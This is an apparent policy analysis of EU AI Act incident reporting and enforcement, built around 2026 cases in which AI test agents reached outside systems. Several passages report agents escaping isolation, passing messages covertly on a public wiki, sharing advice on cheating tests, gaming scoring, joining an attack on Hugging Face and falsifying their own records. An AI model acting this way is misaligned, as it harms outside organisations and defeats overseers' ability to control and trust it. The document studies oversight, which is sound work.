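In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service.

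OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had earlier warnings about how its agents were behaving. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had a security incident of its own on 4 July and shut down the agents' messaging, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages.

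Bastians and Herbosch confirm that OpenAI notified the AI Office, as does *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Neither gives the date. On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded to the incident by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The attack was already public by then, so their comments do not show that OpenAI had filed its report.

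Hugging Face made the first public disclosure on 16 July, when it said that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI told Hugging Face that the agent was its own on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Hugging Face had ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

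### The German-language wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share answers and advice on cheating in tests that OpenAI had set them. Willison, a software developer who writes a blog on AI, dates the first posts to 24 May. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) puts the total at more than 15,000 edits, while *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP report, puts it at about 18,000 messages.

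OpenAI has not said when it found out, but it probably knew in June. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who uncovered the episode, found visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI in June and July. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits. Nolan reports that unnamed employees also told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not answer the allegation about executives.

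It is disputed whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the hijacked German wiki. On Monday 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but the Commission would not say when it was filed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) and Nolan all follow Reuters and treat the report as being about the wiki.

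*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article on a training firm's site, also treats the filing as fact. But it relies on Regnier's statement, so it is not independent evidence.

Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

The two versions may come from different readings of the same remark. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), based on the Belgian news agency Belga, reports Regnier saying only that OpenAI had sent in an incident report and that officials were in close contact with the company. That would be true even if Regnier meant the report on Hugging Face, though readers of an article about the wiki would naturally assume that the report was about the wiki. The Spanish agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), is hardly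 clearer, since it says the Commission confirmed a report "after" the revelation about the wiki.

It is also possible that OpenAI described the wiki in an update to its Hugging Face report, as the Code would allow. The AI Office would then have heard about the wiki from OpenAI without receiving a separate report on it.

The published evidence does not settle which incidents OpenAI reported. More outlets say that it filed a report on the wiki, but they all rely on one short statement. Euractiv's article came later, just after it had questioned the Commission about OpenAI's reporting, but the spokesperson's confirmation in that article was about RubyGems.

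Regnier also warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. These remarks did not directly criticize OpenAI's report, but they suggest that the AI Office may not have been fully satisfied with it.

The public learned of the wiki incident on 4 September, when Reuters reported on the researchers' findings. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. Helmut Leitner, the Austrian software developer who runs the site, had learned of it only when researchers contacted him on 27 August, and OpenAI apparently never contacted him, according to Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*. Leitner did not report it to a regulator himself because he wasn't sure which one was responsible.

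### RubyGems

According to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted the RubyGems registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

OpenAI has not disclosed when it first knew of the activity. It may have learned of it from the researchers, or it may have known for months, as it seems to have with the wiki.

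A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. This is the clearest official statement on any of the four cases because it names the incident.

The researchers published their account on 11 September, a week after the wiki story. OpenAI responded afterwards, so the public again heard from outsiders first.

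### Anthropic and the three organisations

An Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during security tests. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic said weaknesses in a third party's test environment had let its models reach external systems. Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity testing in August with additional safeguards.

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic searched its old test records and found the three cases. They were public by 31 July, when the Commission officials commented on them along with Hugging Face. Anthropic must therefore have learned of them within those ten days, although the access had happened earlier.

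No date for a report to the AI Office is public, and there is no confirmation that Anthropic filed one. The Office later found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Those documents could have included an incident report, but they could equally have been blog posts and technical papers.

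Anthropic's appears to be the only one of the four cases that a company made public before anyone else did. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, and it is also unknown whether the company reported that one.

### The known dates and the Code's deadlines

Two of the Code's deadlines could apply to these cases: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. The table shows when an initial report would have been due under each deadline if the incident was reportable, counting from the day the company learned that its model was involved.

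| Case | When the company knew | Five-day limit | 15-day limit | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 25 July | 4 August | Filed; date not public |
| German-language wiki | Probably by 22 June | 27 June | 7 July | Disputed; no date public |
| RubyGems | Unknown, but probably by 11 September | 16 September at the latest | 26 September at the latest | No formal report by 18 September |
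| Anthropic's three cases | Between 21 and 31 July | Between 26 July and 5 August | Between 5 and 15 August | Unknown |

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the five-day category best. Euractiv had reported OpenAI's notification by 8 September, so OpenAI must have filed between 20 July and that date. It may have met the five-day deadline of 25 July or missed it by more than six weeks. Only OpenAI and the Commission, through its AI Office, can check this. The duty to report already applied on 25 July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

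The 22 June date for the wiki is inferred from the sudden end of the agents' activity. If it is right and the incident was reportable, OpenAI should have filed by 7 July, and a report prompted by the Reuters story would have been about two months late. If the incident caused none of the harms in Article 3(49), the Act set no deadline and OpenAI could choose whether and when to report it.

The absence of a report on the RubyGems incident as of 18 September does not by itself prove that OpenAI breached its reporting duty. If OpenAI first learned of the activity on 11 September, the five-day limit had passed but the 15-day limit had not. If it knew in May or June, both had passed long before.

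Anthropic's position is the hardest to assess. It seems to have disclosed the cases publicly within ten days of starting to look for them, which is fast. But a public post does not replace a report to the AI Office, and a company that publishes quickly could still report late.

### What the AI Office received and what the public learned

The AI Office is confirmed to have received one confidential report, on the Hugging Face incident, and may have received others. If OpenAI followed the Code in its report and updates, the Office may know things about that incident that the public does not. The Office had no formal report on the RubyGems incident a week after the researchers published, so it may have relied on the public account and whatever OpenAI told it informally.

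The public record of the Hugging Face incident is unusually full. OpenAI published an initial post on 21 July and a technical report in August on why its safeguards failed and what it would change. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. METR published the results on 26 August.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs that included the agents' private reasoning. Each transcript was extremely long, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, which they describe as often unreliable.

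In July, Arnold and Llerena described the agents as hacking Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. After the investigation, METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make impossible tasks look solved. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

METR also found that agents falsified small parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for confidential reports too, because a provider's evidence of what its model did will usually come from such records, and the AI Office may see only the provider's description of them.

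OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes a removal.

METR took no fee but had free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

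Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and so have a reason to stay on good terms with them. These criticisms are fair, but OpenAI had first planned only one visit and then invited the researchers back twice to answer questions and supply more complete data.

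Most of what the public knows about the wiki and RubyGems incidents comes from people with no access to OpenAI, who searched the open web for traces of agents. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had apparently reached 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers continuing the search the next day. This method works only when agents leave messages where strangers can read them. It would probably not have uncovered the break-in at Hugging Face, and it cannot show what a company's managers knew.

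After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. When the Commission appeared to confirm that it had received a report about the wiki, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI may not have filed a report about the wiki with either Congress or the EU.

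### Why some incidents may have gone unreported

Late discovery explains some of the delays but not much of the silence. OpenAI could not have reported its role in the Hugging Face attack before it knew of it, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it went looking. But visits from OpenAI-linked addresses in June suggest that OpenAI knew about the wiki episode by then. Those visits and the employees' account are hard to reconcile with The Next Web's argument that none of the monitoring in place caught the episode. Late discovery could excuse OpenAI for not reporting the RubyGems incident during the summer, but not for failing to report it after 11 September if it was reportable.

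The best explanation for the wiki case is that it fell below the reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, the agents stole nothing, and no published account identifies serious damage. Leitner compared it to an attack by internet trolls and told Euractiv that wikis should be built to withstand such interference without damage. He called the episode more an opportunity than a catastrophe. His moderators had to delete a lot of rubbish, but that is hard to describe as serious harm to property.

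The RubyGems case is harder to judge because the two sides describe different events. If the agents only fetched public information, there was nothing to report. If they looked for a way to exploit a security flaw and failed, that would be only a near miss. OpenAI would clearly have had to file a report only if the agents had caused one of the listed harms, and the researchers' allegation, as Euractiv reports it, doesn't include any of them.

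Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported what seems to be its most serious known incident and left out the others. This is plausible, but two unreported events are weak evidence for it if neither met the threshold under any reasonable interpretation. Leaving out an incident with a real victim, such as the intrusion at the Modal Labs customer, would be stronger evidence. However, OpenAI may have included that intrusion in its Hugging Face report, since the same agents were responsible.

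Hennis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Hennis assumes that OpenAI did report the wiki and argues that doing so went beyond what the law required. OpenAI had just promised more openness about misalignment, and the Code assures Signatories that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reading fails if Regnier was talking about Hugging Face.

OpenAI may also be able to argue that the Act does not cover models under test. It seems not to have relied on that argument for the Hugging Face incident, which it reported even though an unreleased prototype played the main role.

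*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. EU law limits that choice, but the company still makes the first decision about whether an event is serious. The threshold for seriousness seems to explain OpenAI's conduct over the wiki, and perhaps over RubyGems, better than late discovery does. OpenAI could confirm or correct this by explaining why it filed no report on RubyGems. Euractiv asked the company for comment but printed no such explanation.

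## What the AI Office can do about a late, thin or missing report

OpenAI did not have to answer when Euractiv asked it about RubyGems. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask such questions formally, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them or gives false answers. The Commission has other powers, including taking a model off the market, but most of them are better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than a missing report.

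| Power | Article | If a report is late or missing | If a report or answer is false or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | The Commission can demand the incident file | The Commission can ask again in more detail |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Only if the answers to a request are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Yes, if the Commission still lacks the information it needs |
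| Required safeguards | 93(1)(b) | Only if an evaluation raises serious concern | Only if an evaluation raises serious concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | Possible on paper, but hard to justify for a filing failure alone | The same |
| Fine | 101 | Yes, for breaching the Act | Yes, with a separate ground for false answers to a request |

### Requests for information

*Article 91*, a page of the European Commission's online copy of the Act, sets out the mildest power. The Commission can ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Article 55, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Since Article 55 requires providers to document serious incidents, the Commission can ask for those records.

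Suppose the provider in the payroll case files a three-line report on 7 March 2027 and leaves out the alert that nobody looked at for two days. The AI Office could request the logs of the agent's session, that week's monitoring alerts and the duty roster. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but it remains responsible for what they write.

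Article 91 covers only the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to demand documents from the payroll company, although that company could volunteer them. Articles 91 to 93 also do not let officials enter a model provider's offices or copy its servers.

### Evaluations of the model

The AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to assess compliance when a request for information has not produced enough, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level.

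The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), define "access" broadly. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

In the payroll case, evaluators could give the model the criminals' instructions and see whether it still follows them. This would test the provider's root cause analysis well, along with any fix it claims to have made. It would not show when the provider first knew about the attack, which is the main question when a report is late. Evaluators with access to the hosting computers might come across old logs, but their access has to fit the evaluation's aims, so the provider could object to a general search.

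The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. This check could shrink the pool further, because people who know the most advanced models well have often worked with the companies that make them.

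### Required measures and removal from the market

Point (a) on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives. It does not include Article 55, so the Commission apparently cannot use it to order a company to file an incident report. This probably matters little, because the Commission can obtain the same facts through a request under Article 91.

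Point (b) allows the Commission to require new safeguards, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Point (c) allows it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, subject only to the general condition that a measure must be necessary and appropriate. If a provider filed a report a month late, withdrawing a model that millions of people use would be hard to justify under that condition. The case would be much stronger if the failure to report had concealed a danger that still existed.

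Under the procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and failure to report an incident could qualify.

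A provider would have a reasonable argument against such an order, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. The Commission based these rules mainly on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it set the procedures for evaluations and fines. The Court of Justice might accept that a regulator needs some way to act in an emergency, but it might also find that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators did not grant.

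### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

The maximum fine is the same whether a company fails to report an incident, ignores a request for information, gives a false answer or refuses access to its model. In each case the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that missed an incident because it had hardly any monitoring could therefore still be fined.

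A missing or late report falls under Article 101(1)(a), which covers breaches of the Act itself. False answers to a request fall under Article 101(1)(b).

It is harder to say which ground for a fine covers a thin incident report. Article 101(1)(b) allows fines when a provider has "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", and the Commission could argue that this includes a report nobody had requested. But the same clause begins with requests under Article 91, and Article 91 links these fines to requests, so it seems better to read the clause as covering only requested information. The Commission would then have to show that the report left out "relevant information" under Article 55, which is a vague standard.

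The AI Office can largely avoid this problem by sending a request first. If officials asked for every alert from that week and the payroll provider again left out the ignored one, it would be much easier to prove that the provider had answered a direct question incompletely.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other areas of EU law build up for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. But it does not explicitly authorise them or set a rate, so the Commission may be unable to use daily penalties to put pressure on a company that does not respond.

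The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the procedural rules, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If a breach continues, the five years start when it ends. A request for information or even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The Code requires Signatories to keep incident records for only five years, so they could discard the records before a slow investigation ends unless the AI Office asks for them early.

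### Learning of an incident from someone else

The AI Office cannot request the file on an incident it doesn't know about. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. OpenAI may have told the AI Office sooner than it told Parliament, but a regulator that relies on companies to report incidents needs other sources too.

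Employees are probably the best source on an incident that a company has hidden, because they may have seen the logs or heard managers decide not to report it. People who work with providers of AI models or systems can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki could have used it, although an American employee might reasonably wonder how much protection EU law would give them.

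Companies that build on a model can themselves complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. In the Belgian hospital case, the software firm could do this if the developer ignored its message about the fatal dose. The Commission would have to hear the firm's views before closing any formal proceedings that resulted. But the firm might prefer to keep quiet because it needs the developer's model.

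The general complaint tool is less useful here, because the European Commission describes it as a way to report providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. Someone harmed by ChatGPT could use it, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. It is not clearly meant for someone like Helmut Leitner, whose wiki filled up with messages from agents in OpenAI's internal tests.

Under *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the Scientific Panel may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, after informing the AI Board. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree to the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 of the current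 60.

Getting a majority of 60 part-time experts to back an alert is a slow way to respond to an incident that must be reported within two days. The alert must also concern a risk, so members who suspected that a company had concealed an incident would have to explain what danger the model still posed. The panel's advantage is its expertise, as the European Commission lists Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio among its members, and both helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel does not mention any alert.

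The panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information, if it needs the answer for its own work.

### The first requests

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents when its powers began, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a 1 August Reuters story carried by ARY News.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so this date probably comes from someone close to the process. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), published on 9 September, puts the requests in that week instead. The later date may be when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive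 vice-president for technology, confirmed them in an interview.

Mätzler adds that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for leaving a "simple" request unanswered, as long as it does not mislead the Commission. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such exception, so a model provider would be unwise to rely on the title.

The requests covered how companies protect their models and buildings, in particular how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. Nemko Digital reports that the Commission also asked what access outside evaluators get, whether companies act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitor use of a model after release. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Those may have included incident reporting, but neither account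 mentions it. The question about monitoring is relevant to reporting because a company that cannot see how people use its model will miss incidents.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, but none had replied by the time it published. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

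The Commission's questions about the summer's incidents became public in October. On 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel the same day that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

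The October requests may have been new, or the press may only then have learned who had received the August ones. Stanciuc says the Commission sent the October requests that month. A second round seems more likely because they concerned particular break-ins, while the August questions were general.

The judgment that the voluntary documents were insufficient could matter later, because the AI Office had to send formal requests before it could test a model for compliance. It can run those tests only if its requests have not produced enough information.

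### The investigations reportedly planned

Formal proceedings against both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg story of 4 December, which Stanciuc summarises. Reuters also carried the news that day, in Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), but attributed it to Bloomberg, so this is not separate confirmation. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

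Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. They also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such research, given its research exemption.

If this account is right, the first case may have little to do with late or missing reports. Risk assessment and incident reporting are separate duties under Article 55, and the Commission could fine a provider for a poor risk assessment even if it had reported every incident on time. That may be the safer course, because the Commission would have to prove only that the provider had failed to assess a risk properly, not that an incident had caused one of the harms in Article 3(49). But providers would then learn little about how severe an incident must be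 before they have to report it.

The main effect of opening proceedings would be to start the procedure that may end in a fine. It would not mean that the Commission had found a breach, and the Commission can already request information and evaluate models without taking this step. The procedure could take a long time, and Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed, but none led to a fine in the first year.

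### Too few people to check what companies send

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web gave a slightly lower figure in July, 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, perhaps because the two sources counted at different times.

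About 40 people at the AI Office have to read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports from all the largest developers, run evaluations, and prepare any case for a fine. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks.

The shortage matters most when a report looks complete. An official can notice a blank field in minutes. Finding an error in a plausible root cause analysis takes longer, because someone has to request the logs, read them and perhaps test the model. Even then, the logs come from the provider, which chooses how to search for them.

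According to The Next Web, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled in the months before August to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen had told Parliament that access would become mandatory once the enforcement powers took effect. A company that now refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, so access should improve.

### Conduct before August 2026

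The best-known incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines. The duty to report already existed, but EU law generally forbids punishing conduct with a penalty that did not apply at the time. If OpenAI filed its Hugging Face report a few days late but before 2 August, the Commission probably cannot fine it for the delay.

If a report was still missing on 2 August, the Commission could argue that the company breaches Article 55 on every day it fails to report, including the days after the Commission's powers began. The procedural rules recognise continuing breaches, though only for calculating the five-year limit. Under this argument, a company that never reported a serious incident from June 2026 would be in a worse position than one that reported it six weeks late in July, which seems fair.

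If OpenAI learned of its agents' activity at RubyGems only in September, any duty to report it arose after the power to fine took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic also answered the October requests after that power took effect, so neither could argue that the rules were too new if it concealed an incident in its reply.

### How signing the Code affects enforcement

When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take account of the commitments a provider has made under a code of practice. The article does not specify whether they should reduce the fine. A Signatory that made an honest effort to follow the Code could expect some leniency. But if it promised to report a cybersecurity breach within five days and took six weeks, it has broken a precise commitment as well as a vague law, and the Commission might reasonably count that against it.

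Good relations with the AI Office may matter more in practice than the signature. According to Virkkunen, the Commission did not send some providers a formal request in August because it was already in close dialogue with them. This saves time for a small regulator. But while a false answer to a formal request can lead to a fine under Article 101(1)(b), one given in an informal meeting cannot on the narrower reading of that clause. If the AI Office wants to rely on a company's account of an incident, it should put its questions in writing under Article 91, even if it trusts the company.

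## What the law keeps confidential and what must be published

A company's written answers to the AI Office are as confidential as its incident reports. The Act and the Code lead to extensive documentation of each of the most capable models, but the public can expect to see only a small part of it. Signatories may have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but nobody has to publish an incident report in any form.

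| Document | Who holds it | Who else may see it | Public version required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The provider and the AI Office | National authorities, if the provider or the AI Office sends it to them | No |
| Full evaluation records | The provider, and the AI Office if it asks for them | Experts whom the AI Office appoints | No |
| Model Report | The provider and the AI Office | Experts whom the AI Office appoints | A summary, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
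| Framework | The provider and the AI Office | Experts whom the AI Office appoints | A summary, on the same condition |
| Answers to formal requests | The provider and the AI Office | In a case that may end in a fine, the accused company's outside lawyers | No |

The Code commits only its signatories to publishing the two summaries. Neither Article 55 nor the Code entitles victims, such as the payroll company or the family of the patient in the Belgian hospital, to read the provider's report.

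### What Article 78 protects

Article 55(3), as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, places "any information or documentation obtained pursuant to this Article", including incident reports, under the confidentiality rules of Article 78. The Commission receives answers to formal requests under Article 91 instead, but Article 78 protects them directly because it applies to whatever the authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks. A recital to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* confirms that the same protection applies to Frameworks and everything else Signatories send under the safety chapter.

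The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* lists the protected interests: intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code; the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information.

Several of these interests would apply to the report on the payroll attack. The root cause analysis might reveal how the company trains its models, which is a trade secret. The instructions that got past the safeguards could help other criminals, and the account of the intruders could alert them to a police investigation. But publishing the date of the attack and the number of employees affected probably wouldn't harm any of these interests.

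Article 78 requires authorities to respect confidentiality in order to protect "in particular" the interests it lists, so the list is not exhaustive. It does not make whole documents secret, so the AI Office could probably publish a harmless extract, or a yearly count of incident reports by type of harm, without breaking the law. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires it to publish either.

The confidentiality rules bind the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. That includes outside experts who test models for the AI Office. Under its procedural rules, the Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them and may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

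Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, protect it against cyberattacks, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. The AI Office may therefore no longer have an incident report if a historian asks for it in ten years.

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, like the reporting duty, so it covered any report OpenAI filed in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute gives a date one year later for Article 78, which appears to be a mistake.

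### Who else can receive the information

In a case that may lead to a fine, the procedural rules give the accused provider limited access to the Commission's file, but only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Normally only a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file, and they may not share its contents with their client. For example, if the Commission used a Google incident report as evidence against OpenAI, OpenAI's outside lawyers could read the full report but its engineers could not.

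In such a case the Commission can also release information that a company claims is confidential, if it rejects the claim or finds "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision to disclose the information, but must wait at least a week after notifying the company before releasing it.

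National authorities may receive an incident report from the provider. Article 78(4) preserves the right of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality doesn't prevent the AI Office from telling the Dutch authorities about the payroll attack or warning other firms that use the same software. It also doesn't affect any duty under national criminal law to give information.

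According to Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, a copy of the text from before the 2026 amendments, a national authority can also ask the AI Office for information about the model underlying a high-risk system if it cannot finish investigating the system without it. The authority must keep that information confidential.

Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have an arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

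Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the United States to learn about incidents that U.S. law might not require companies to report. In July 2026, they wrote that the governments still had to set up an information-sharing system. The governments would also have to decide which American body counts as a "regulatory authority", since an agency that only tests models might not qualify.

### A company may publish its own report

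These confidentiality rules do not stop a provider from publishing what it sent. Article 78 protects information that authorities and others obtain while applying the Act, and a provider does not obtain its own logs that way. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack even though the AI Office must keep its copy of the incident report confidential. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* expressly allows a Signatory to deliver its Model Report "through a publicly accessible link", so a company may publish the whole document.

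Other laws and contracts still apply. The provider of the payroll agent would have to remove personal data about employees, and its contracts might prevent it from naming customers. But Article 78 would be a poor excuse for refusing to publish anything.

The freedom to publish gives the company an advantage over its regulator. Suppose the provider released a flattering account of the payroll attack and left out the alert that nobody looked at for two days. Officials who had read the confidential report would notice the omission, but they could not simply publish the report to correct it.

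### The records a company keeps and the summaries it publishes

Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, signatories keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations they ran and the safety measures they adopted. They must keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and provide them if the AI Office asks. They also keep track of their main decisions about systemic risk, but they don't have to gather that information in one place until it is requested.

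The Model Report contains the evaluation results that matter for understanding systemic risk. The AI Office has to ask for the remaining detail, so it needs to know enough about a test to realise something may be missing.

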